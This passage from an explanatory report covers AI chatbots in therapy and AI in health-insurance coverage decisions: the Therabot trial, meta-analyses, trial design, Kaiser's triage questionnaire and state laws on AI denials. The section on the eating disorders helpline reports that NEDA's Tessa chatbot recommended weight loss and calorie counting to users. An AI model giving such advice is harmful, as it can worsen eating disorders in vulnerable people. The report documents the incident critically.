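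Because mental health claims are small and frequent, cheap review may change insurers' calculations more in mental health than in other areas of care. Insurers could use software to check every therapy session or to approve routine sessions immediately, but public figures do not show which use is more common.

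## Trials and incidents of AI doing therapists' work

An insurer or clinic can also spend less on therapy by giving patients something cheaper rather than refusing care. Software can now do parts of a therapist's job, from intake questions to treatment. A patient who gets an app instead of weekly sessions may never receive a denial they could appeal.

Whether using AI for therapists' work helps or harms patients depends on what care they would otherwise have had. For someone who would have had no care, a chatbot only has to be safe and better than nothing. If AI works alongside a clinician, the comparison is with the same clinician working alone. If AI replaces a clinician, it has to do about as well as the clinician did, or be so cheap that many more people get help. Most trials so far address the first situation, but most disputes are about replacing clinicians.

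### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025), tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that writes its own replies. Its developers trained it on examples of established methods, including cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot on their phones and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, users received daily prompts and could start a conversation whenever they liked.

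Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, anxiety symptoms by 31 percent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 percent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Users also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as they could a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

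Therabot's users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, but the percentages overstate the chatbot's effect because they compare users with themselves a month earlier. People often seek help when they feel worst, and some then improve without treatment. If depression symptoms on the waiting list had fallen by 15 percent, for example, Therabot would account for about 36 of the 51 percentage points.

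Nearly three-quarters of the users were getting no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care*. For people like them, a waiting list is a fair comparison, and the trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help for a month, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers credited Therabot's grounding in proven therapies, its constant availability and its natural conversation, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The waiting list offered none of these, nor any attention at all, so the trial can't separate their effects.

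### Smaller effects in other trials

The results are less impressive across a wider range of chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, pooled ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants and eight of anxiety with 1,161. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

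| Symptoms | Average effect of the chatbot (95% confidence interval) | Control patients who ended worse off than the average chatbot user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Depression | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | About 66% |
| Anxiety | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | About 51% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and a treatment with no effect would score 50 percent. The chatbots therefore helped moderately with depression and hardly at all with anxiety. Results also varied among the depression studies more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

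Early trials had found much the same. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that college students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only written information, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but they were no less anxious than those students. Therabot's better result for anxiety may be due to its more natural conversation or to its control group receiving nothing.

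The benefits may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. It also cites another review's estimate that only 16 percent of chatbot treatments based on large language models had undergone rigorous testing of their clinical effects. Both reviews covered only studies published before the Therabot trial. Newer models may do better, but each would need its own trial.

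### What would show that a chatbot equals a therapist

Suppose patients begin with an average depression score of 16. After eight weeks, those on a waiting list average 14, those using a chatbot 11 and those seeing a therapist 8. Compared with the waiting list, the chatbot lowers the score by three points and the therapist by six. A trial without the therapist group would not show that the chatbot provides only half the therapist's benefit.

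The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* reports that, in trials, some but not all AI-guided programs did about as well as traditional CBT, and that fully automated chatbots have matched traditional therapy over periods such as two months. However, a small trial can find no significant difference only because it has too few patients to detect one.

In a noninferiority trial, researchers first decide how much worse than a therapist a chatbot could be and still be acceptable. If therapy beats no treatment by 0.6 standard deviations, setting this margin at 0.2 means the chatbot must keep at least two-thirds of the benefit. The chatbot passes if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lies below that margin. An equivalence trial also checks that the chatbot isn't much better, which a payer has less reason to worry about.

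The number of patients each group needs is roughly

15.7 ÷ margin²

If two treatments are equally effective, a trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual standard of proof, that one is not worse than the other by more than 0.2 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a large advantage of 0.8 standard deviations over a waiting list, a trial needs only about 25 per group. This difference helps explain why trials against waiting lists are so common.

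*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessment alone. The comparison with ChatGPT is useful to a payer, because there is little point in buying a specialized product that works no better than one many patients already have. But the trial also illustrates the problem of small samples, because with about 60 people in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

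A convincing trial would also have to include the patients a payer intends to switch to the chatbot. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that most studies focus on mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often exclude people with severe, multiple or high-risk conditions. It argues that developers should either test chatbots on a wider range of patients or market them only for limited purposes, such as managing mild depression. Therapists adapt to people who arrive in crisis or want deep, long-term change, while a chatbot may suit mainly those who want information or short-term skills training.

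Detecting rare harms requires even more patients. If none of 106 users attempted suicide during a trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. According to Dartmouth, Therabot's own researchers warned that generative AI without a clinician's oversight can be dangerous to people in a crisis.

### AI under a therapist's supervision

Some online CBT programs already use little of a therapist's time. Patients work through lessons and exercises, and a therapist sends written feedback. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) tested whether AI could write that feedback. The researchers assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. The feedback came from a human or from an AI whose messages a psychologist had checked, and the researchers told patients, truthfully or not, which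 one had written it.

This design separates the effect of the words from the effect of believing that a person wrote them. If AI feedback worked only when patients thought it came from a human, a clinic that told them the source would lose the benefit. Having a psychologist check the messages makes the process safer but saves less time. If writing a message takes ten minutes and checking one takes four, the clinic saves six minutes per message rather than ten.

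So far, clinicians mostly use AI for paperwork. Nearly 40 products transcribe sessions or help with documentation, according to NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026). Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called the help with paperwork a clear benefit, because paperwork takes time away from patients. As of April 2026, Wright had not seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, expects therapists to keep treating patients while chatbots help with homework and practice between sessions. That could improve care, though a clinic could also use the time saved to give each therapist more patients.

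### The eating disorders helpline

An early attempt to replace people with a chatbot failed within days. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, decided to close the helpline it had run for more than 20 years and direct people to Tessa, a chatbot whose development it had funded. Nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in the year before it closed, according to NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

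NEDA's managers said demand was rising, a largely volunteer staff created legal risks, and some people waited a week or more for information (Fortune, 2023). The small paid staff believed NEDA was punishing them for forming a union. They said that four days after unionizing, they learned they would lose their jobs (Gizmodo). The timing supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, and the long waits could also have been a real problem.

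The National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA) took its chatbot, Tessa, offline less than a week after its plans to use it became public, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023). Tessa had recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, advice that can make an eating disorder worse. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA dismissed an advocate's complaint, then deleted its statement after seeing evidence.

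Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, using scripted replies. The harmful advice came from AI features added later, according to Michigan Public (2023). Evidence about the scripted version was therefore of little use in judging the one people were using, and preventing eating disorders was a different task from helping people who already had one. NEDA still closed the helpline, on June 1 according to the staff in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (2023), after Tessa had gone offline. NEDA no longer had to pay helpline staff, and callers could no longer reach either the staff or the chatbot.

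### Kaiser's online questionnaire

Kaiser Permanente both insures its members and provides their care. It pays for their treatment out of the premiums it collects, so it has the same reason to economize as a clinic under capitation. Therapists in its Northern California region accuse it of replacing clinicians with clerks and software in triage, which determines what care a patient needs and how soon.

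The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents the therapists, complained to state and federal regulators (NUHW 2026). The union says that until late 2023, a licensed therapist spent 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with each new patient, asked about self-harm and chose the next step. Clerical staff now read scripted questions in calls that typically last less than three minutes. People who think they have anxiety or depression can instead fill out an online questionnaire, which recommends care within seconds.

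The questionnaire's 15 questions come from two standard screening tests. One is the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression test, but Kaiser leaves out its question about thoughts of death or self-harm. On an introductory page, Kaiser tells anyone with thoughts of self-harm to phone a clinic instead. That warning protects only people who read it and are willing to call. The union submitted four test runs with different answers.

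| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the system offered |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress management, self-care apps and classes, or a call to a clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

Meru's 12-week program combines videos and app activities with up to four video sessions with a licensed therapist, according to *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026). If a therapy session costs $100, giving a patient four sessions instead of twelve saves $800, before the cost of the app. Using a questionnaire instead of a 15-minute call with a clinician probably saves a few dollars. Most of the savings therefore depend on which care the questionnaire directs patients to.

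Sending people with milder symptoms to a lighter program first can make sense, since it keeps therapists free for those who need them most. The system also offered a Kaiser therapist to the person with the worst scores, though it did not show how soon. But the person who scored 14 on the usual nine-question scale, one point below "moderately severe", saw only Meru's program and an option to decline an appointment.

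Kaiser told CalMatters that the tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). It described the questionnaire as an additional way to get care and said patients can call a person at any point. Kaiser had written in a blog post that a professional reviews the answers and responds within four hours, which is hard to reconcile with recommendations that appear in seconds. California's Department of Managed Health Care is investigating the complaint.

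Therapists describe serious errors. One told Romeo that the new system had missed self-harm and a previous suicide attempt, and delayed care by weeks in some cases. The accounts come from union members during contract talks, and the union helps fund Capital & Main, the outlet that published them. Licensed clinicians also make mistakes in short phone calls, and neither the complaint nor Kaiser's statements give an error rate for the old system or the new one.

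Regulators had already objected to Kaiser's questionnaires. In February 2026, according to the Department of Labor, the company settled allegations that it had too few mental health providers and had used patients' answers to improperly keep them from care. It agreed to pay more than $28 million to members who had gone outside its network between 2021 and 2024. Kaiser says that case did not involve AI. As with ALERT, a simple scoring rule would be enough to cause the alleged harm.

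### A promise not to replace therapists

The 2,400 therapists and other mental health workers in Northern California have also made AI an issue in their contract talks. Their last contract expired in September 2025, and they held a one-day strike in March 2026. They want Kaiser to agree that AI will assist them and not replace them. The union told KQED that Kaiser has refused and has proposed making layoffs easier (*'Unacceptable': San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser's Approach to AI in Mental Health*). A union negotiator also said some members fear that automated triage will lead to therapy by chatbot.

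Kaiser offered to form a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to make recommendations about AI, but the union rejected the offer, according to *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (Sims and Smith, 2026), a message from two Kaiser executives. Kaiser modeled the offer on its agreement with a different group of unions, an agreement that MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) called a landmark. A committee could catch problems that managers miss, but if it could only advise, Kaiser would remain free to replace therapists. The two sides planned four days of mediation in August, according to *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026). San Francisco's Board of Supervisors then passed a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*).

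The city has a direct interest because it, the school district and other public employers together paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees. Kaiser keeps any savings from cheaper triage unless it lowers premiums or spends more on care.

One therapist told the supervisors that Kaiser's aim was "saving a buck." That is an inference from staff cuts and from Kaiser's refusal to make the promise. In the Wit case, by contrast, a judge heard evidence that United's finance staff had influenced its coverage guidelines. Kaiser may have refused simply to keep its options open while the technology changes. It also says it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 expanding its mental health facilities and provider networks, but one of its triage teams, in Walnut Creek, has shrunk from nine clinicians to three.

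### AI at the front door

Kaiser told NPR in spring 2026 that it was evaluating software from Limbic, a British company, but not yet using it. Limbic sells an intake assistant and a chatbot, Limbic Care, that teaches CBT skills at any hour. Its founder told NPR that Limbic was in use across 63 percent of Britain's National Health Service and was serving patients in 13 US states. The health service is publicly funded, so any time the intake software saves could go toward shorter waits or a smaller budget. The company's figures do not show which of these happened or how patients fared.

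Rogers Behavioral Health, an American treatment provider with facilities in ten states, announced a partnership with Limbic in late 2024. Rogers has used a chatbot and a voice agent to collect information from new patients. Workers told Romeo that patients then arrived in the wrong programs more often. One described a highly suicidal patient who needed a hospital bed but entered the least intensive program in the building. Rogers answered that only licensed clinicians decide on admission and placement, and that the software gives staff more time for patients.

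Both accounts could be true if clinicians make the decision from a summary that leaves something out. A wish to spend less on treatment doesn't easily explain these errors, because if insurers pay Rogers for each day or program, it earns less when it places a patient in too light a program. Savings on intake staff are a more likely motive, but that too is a guess. The workers' reports lack a count of misplacements before and after the software arrived.

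### More care or cheaper care

The best argument for AI therapy is that the shortage of therapists leaves many people with no care. Even a treatment much less effective than a therapist's could do more good in total if it were cheap enough.

Suppose a public clinic has $12,000. It can give ten people 12 therapy sessions each at $100 a session, and four of them recover who otherwise would not have. Or it can give 240 people a chatbot at $50 each, and if the chatbot helps one in 20, 12 people recover. But if computer staff and clinical oversight bring the chatbot's cost to $300 per person, the same money covers 40 people and two recover. Torous warned NPR that these systems can be very expensive to run and that most small practices and community clinics lack the infrastructure. Whether the chatbot is a better use of the clinic's money therefore depends on costs that a subscription fee may leave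 out.

Access also depends on whether clinics keep their therapists. If 1,000 people a year ask a clinic for therapy and its staff can treat 600, 400 go without care. If the clinic offers everyone a chatbot first and 200 people need nothing more, only 200 go without. But if the clinic then cuts its staff so that they can treat only 400, the number going without returns to 400, and the only benefit is that the clinic saves money.

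The worst outcome would be for a chatbot to become the only treatment a plan will pay for, but evidence of this is still limited. NEDA removed the human alternative, but it was a charity running a helpline, not an insurer. Kaiser used a questionnaire and offered one person with moderate symptoms only one kind of therapy, but that therapy still included a human therapist. The history of carve-outs is more worrying, since one Medicaid carve-out sharply reduced the therapy it paid for. Some state laws now restrict AI therapy, which protects patients from poor substitutes but may keep a useful tool from people who have no therapist.

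Reported waiting times could hide such a shift. Kaiser says it now consistently meets California's rules on timely access to care. A plan that sends people to an app the same day can report very short waits, even if those who need a therapist reach one no sooner. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences considers it unclear whether AI tools mainly lead people to human care or replace it. A purchaser could find out by tracking how many people who start with an app ask for a therapist, how many of them get one, and how long it takes.

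## Laws and rules on AI in coverage and therapy since 2023

Most American rules on AI in health insurance come from the states. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in May 2026 that Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in health care. California and Illinois passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide for insurers, describes seven more from 2026.

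| State | In force | Notable provision |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 2026 | Insurers must report what share of their denials AI aided |
| Iowa | July 2026 | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for a denial |
| Alabama | October 2026 | Insurers must certify each year that their AI does not discriminate |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Applies to firms that manage mental health benefits, and bars coverage of psychotherapy delivered by AI |
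| Georgia | January 2027 | Expressly permits AI, but a licensed clinician must approve denials |
| Utah | January 2027 | Insurers must disclose their use of AI and publish denial figures |
| Illinois | January 2028 | A human must review any change of a billing code to a cheaper one |

### A reviewer who approves denials in seconds

One way to judge these laws is to apply them to a case like the one alleged at Cigna. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a patient ten more therapy sessions, and a licensed psychiatrist on the insurer's staff approves the refusal a few seconds later without opening the file.

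The most common rule requires a clinician to make the denial. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Health care services appeals, complaints, and external independent reviews*, in force since January 2025, an insurer must ensure that "only a clinical peer makes any adverse determination" based on medical necessity. The psychiatrist is a clinical peer and made the decision, so the insurer complies. The statute sets no minimum for how long or how carefully the psychiatrist must review the case. Nebraska's law instead prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A judge might find that the software was the sole basis if the psychiatrist added nothing, but the insurer would reply that a doctor had agreed with the software.

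Other laws require insurers to consider the individual patient. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires insurers that use AI to consider "clinical circumstances unique to the enrollee". This should stop software from judging a patient only by averages for similar patients. But software that reads the patient's own record meets the requirement, even if no doctor reads the record. A company representative can also satisfy the requirement by signing an attestation that relies on internal policies and outside vendors. Alabama can fine an insurer up to $5,000, but only for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice. An insurer would recover that amount by refusing 42 therapy sessions at $120 each. The state can also suspend the insurer's license, which is a much more serious penalty but hard to impose on a company that covers many residents.

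The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires an insurer to tell regulators, clinicians in its network and members "if the insurer uses artificial intelligence" to review requests. This disclosure would not expose the psychiatrist either, because members would learn that software played some part but not that a doctor had spent only seconds on their case. Insurers must also report how many requests they approve and deny, but the figures they send the state combine all services, so they won't show whether therapy is denied more often than surgery.

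Another clause in the same Utah law fits the example much better, because a psychiatrist who never opened the file would break it. The clause requires anyone who refuses care on medical grounds to exercise "independent medical judgment" and forbids them from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), requires insurers to ensure that the performance and outcomes of their software are "periodically reviewed and revised to maximize accuracy and reliability", but it does not define accuracy. If an insurer measured accuracy by how often its own doctors agreed with the software, doctors who hurriedly approved its recommendations would make it look almost perfect. Comparing a sample of decisions with the judgments of independent clinicians would expose the problem.

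California's law also requires a clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in a few seconds. Washington adopted a similar rule, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

Proving a violation would still require evidence, such as computer logs that show when the psychiatrist opened and closed each case. In 2025 the Texas Legislature gave the state's insurance commissioner power to "audit and inspect at any time" how reviewers use automated systems. An inspection could catch the psychiatrist if the commissioner requested the logs. Texas also bars insurers from using such a system to make a denial "wholly or partly". That ban might cover a denial that software recommends and a doctor simply accepts. But an earlier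 version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred software from suggesting or recommending denials, and the final law does not, so insurers can argue that legislators chose to allow recommendations.

Requiring a psychiatrist to read the file would cost insurers little. Suppose software checks each request for $1 and flags one in ten for refusal, and a psychiatrist paid $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged case. The psychiatrist's time adds $25 per flagged case, or $2.50 per request. If the psychiatrist upholds every refusal and patients appeal 1 percent of them, the review lowers the insurer's average gain from checking a $120 therapy session from about $11 to $8. If the psychiatrist rejects half of the software's recommendations, the gain falls to about $2. Careful review helps patients mainly when psychiatrists feel free to disagree with the software.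 A manager could discourage such disagreement by setting a target for denials, without breaking any rule about reading the file.

### Decisions the laws do not reach

Some laws define AI so narrowly that they exclude the software behind the best-documented complaints. Alabama's covers only systems that can improve by learning from experience, while ALERT and Cigna's PxDx relied mostly on fixed rules. The Texas and California laws cover algorithms of any kind.

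The rules on who may deny care also apply only to denials. Under ALERT, when a therapist agreed to cut the number of sessions, there was no denial on record. An insurer could use AI to decide which therapists to call, and the laws on denials would not apply to cases where the therapist agreed to fewer sessions.

KFF found that nearly all the state laws concern medical necessity and do not necessarily cover refusals for administrative reasons. Medical necessity accounts for only a small share of refusals in HealthCare.gov plans. Kaiser's online questionnaire may fall outside California's law because the law deals with requests that clinicians make for patients. A member who fills out the form and is offered a lighter program has had no such request refused.

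Rules based on results are harder to avoid. A 2026 Maryland law requires insurers to report their denials every quarter and lets the state investigate significant increases, according to RISE. An increase like UnitedHealthcare's in denials of care after hospital stays would show up in such reports regardless of the software used, although those denials were in Medicare Advantage plans, which state insurance law generally does not cover. An increase can have innocent causes, so the figures would help the state decide what to investigate but would not prove wrongdoing.

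### The commissioners' model bulletin

States without such a law often have guidance. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, for states to send to insurers. KFF reported that at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin's stated purpose is to "remind" insurers of their duties when they use software to make decisions that affect consumers. It covers every kind of insurance and every stage from pricing to claims. Insurers should have written policies on AI, and regulators may ask how a company developed and tested a system, even if it bought the system from someone else.

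The bulletin contains no new ban, so it would not make the psychiatrist's hurried approval illegal in states where it is now legal, but it could help regulators discover the practice. Regulators have reason to look, because Mello and colleagues report that a significant share of insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

The commissioners have also drafted standard questions for examining insurers' AI. They planned to pilot them in 12 states from March to September 2026, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reported that insurers' trade groups asked for the pilot to be voluntary. If it were, regulators might learn the least about insurers that do little testing of their own tools.

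### Federal rules and the plans that states cannot regulate

A 2023 rule and 2024 guidance from CMS bar Medicare Advantage plans from deciding medical necessity with software that does not consider the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review every denial based on medical necessity. A plan may therefore use a forecast of how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not end coverage on the forecast alone. Mello and colleagues point out that plans do not have to set up any process to ensure compliance.

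In 2024 the Biden administration proposed further rules on bias in these plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. However, a separate 2024 regulation prohibits insurers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that these tools include software for prior authorization. The regulation also requires insurers to look for and reduce such discrimination, which they can't do without testing their tools.

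The rules for Medicaid are older and vaguer. When a private Medicaid plan refuses care, federal regulations require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make the decision, but they do not mention AI. The commission that advises Congress on Medicaid has drafted recommendations on automation in prior authorization. Without waiting for federal action, states can write requirements into their contracts with plans, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI. These contracts matter for mental health care because United aimed the successor to ALERT largely at Medicaid plans.

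The largest gap is in employer coverage. ERISA would probably override state AI laws for self-insured plans, as it overrode earlier state protections. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, so probably more than 78 million people are beyond the reach of state law. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* puts the number at 156 million, which is too high because it counts everyone with employer coverage, including people whose employers buy state-regulated insurance.

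United's record suggests that an insurer may change its software to satisfy one state without making the same change everywhere, even if using one version would be simpler. After the 2021 settlement over ALERT, United ran a similar program mainly in plans that the settlement did not cover.

The Labor Department has not said what ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review means when software does part of the review. Employers also have a duty to monitor the companies that handle their claims. According to KFF, workers have not yet won a case against an employer for neglecting this duty in a health plan.

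### Enforcement and the insurers' pledge

There has been little visible enforcement of the new AI laws. KFF's May 2026 review gives no example of a penalty under any of them. By then, the California and Illinois laws had been in force for 16 months, and several others had not yet taken effect.

The most relevant enforcement so far is the Labor Department's case against the claims administrator accused of refusing claims in bulk. The case ended in a settlement, which binds only that company. Relying on ERISA, a law half a century old, the department argued that the practice broke both the law's rules on claims and the administrator's duty to act in members' interests. The department had to show only that nobody had made the individual judgment the plan promised, not that the company had used AI. On the same reasoning, it could pursue an insurer whose psychiatrist signed refusals without opening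 the files.

In a 2025 pledge, insurers promised that medical professionals would review clinical denials. This promise may have changed little, because the industry said its members already did this. The pledge also sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

Other parts of the pledge are easier to check. Insurers promised that by 2027 they would immediately answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests, and outsiders could measure this if insurers published the figures. Some insurers chose not to sign an update to the pledge in 2026, which is discouraging but does not show that they broke the original.

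### The case against the laws

Lawyers who advise insurers have criticized the drafting of California's law. Reed Smith (2024) called it "both prescriptive and vague". One provision bars software from "directly or indirectly" causing harm to a member, and almost any refusal of coverage might do that. Proskauer objected in *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* that such requirements are not specific enough and are imposed on a young industry. An insurer that can't tell what the law allows may avoid useful software.

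Another complaint is that the laws repeat existing duties. California required licensed clinicians to make denials long before it passed a law about AI, and accreditors had required much the same since the 1990s. Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* argues that regulators already have the authority to scrutinize insurers' AI, and the Labor Department's settlement supports the point. Insurers that operate in several states must also handle different disclosure formats, audits and reporting dates. This work adds to premiums and may not help patients if the rules require only a signature.

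The claim that the laws slow down useful tools is weaker in most states. Georgia expressly allows insurers to automate tasks, Iowa lets AI do the first review of a request, and Texas exempts administrative support and fraud detection. All three restrict denials but not automatic approvals.

California's law is less clear about whether AI may approve care. It says that only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", and approving a request is arguably such a determination. If so, the law would forbid the instant approvals that could help patients most. The state's 2025 guidance repeats this wording without settling the question. Legislators could clarify that the restriction applies only to decisions to deny, delay or reduce care.

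### Limits on AI therapy

A few states also restrict AI that treats patients. Illinois's law, from August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it conduct therapy with patients or make treatment decisions on its own. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Nevada's law, passed two months earlier, bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah's lighter rules, from the same year, require mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human and bar the chatbots' owners from selling what users reveal about their health.

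Illinois law bars clinics from replacing their therapists with a chatbot like Therabot, which protects people who would otherwise see a therapist. But it also bars offering Therabot as treatment to people who would otherwise have no care, despite the trial in its favor. They could still use a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as therapy, but it may never have gone through a clinical trial.

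Colorado's new law regulates payment instead. From January 2027, the insurers it covers may not pay for psychotherapy that AI delivers. The ban addresses the fear that a chatbot will become the only treatment a plan pays for, but it also stops plans from covering a chatbot for people on a waiting list. A narrower rule could let plans cover AI therapy as long as members could still see a human therapist within a set time.

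The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates mental health apps according to what their makers claim. A company that says its app treats depression is selling a medical device and generally needs the agency's authorization, while one that sells a similar app to reduce stress usually does not. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorized any mental health device that used it. Woebot's maker had closed its therapy app that summer, and the company's founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

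Together, these rules encourage companies to avoid calling their products treatment. Nevada penalizes companies for making that claim and the FDA requires evidence for it, while a "wellness" app can reach the same depressed users without a trial. KFF reports that some people also want the FDA to examine insurers' coverage algorithms before use, as it does AI in medical devices. That would produce the evidence on accuracy that is now missing, but it could delay software that only speeds up approvals.

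### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 congressional Republicans failed to get a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget law. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. According to the order, American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

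The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. The threat of a federal lawsuit does put pressure on states, but seven still passed laws on AI in coverage in 2026, including Republican strongholds such as Alabama and Utah and Democratic ones such as Washington. Voters in both parties are uneasy about AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll cited by KFF Health News, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about it.

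In 2026 the administration published a framework in which it asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. The framework would leave in place general state laws that "protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". States have traditionally regulated insurance, but the framework does not specify whether their insurance rules would be overridden or left in place.

If Congress overrides state AI laws, the wording of each law could determine whether it survives. Texas's ban names automated systems, so a court could easily treat it as an AI law. Utah's requirement of independent medical judgment applies whether the recommendation comes from software, a nurse or a manager, which makes it look more like an ordinary insurance rule. Laws that regulate the reviewer's conduct may therefore be more likely to survive, and they also cover simple programs like ALERT.

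Congress had not passed such an override by early December 2026, and Horowitz's *States are writing their own playbook* (2026) described states still setting their own rules on chatbots and AI in mental health. Some members of Congress want stricter federal rules. PYMNTS's *Congress Returns With Sweeping AI Bills Targeting Superintelligence, Health Insurance* (2026) reported on a group of AI bills introduced around the start of September. Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* summarizes a House bill that would require a licensed professional to evaluate each patient independently and forbid insurers to presume that the software is right. The bill would also count AI review as a treatment limitation under parity law. A plan that used AI to question psychotherapy would then have to show that it used AI no more strictly there than for comparable medical care, much as California's regulators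 compared ALERT with United's treatment of medical visits.
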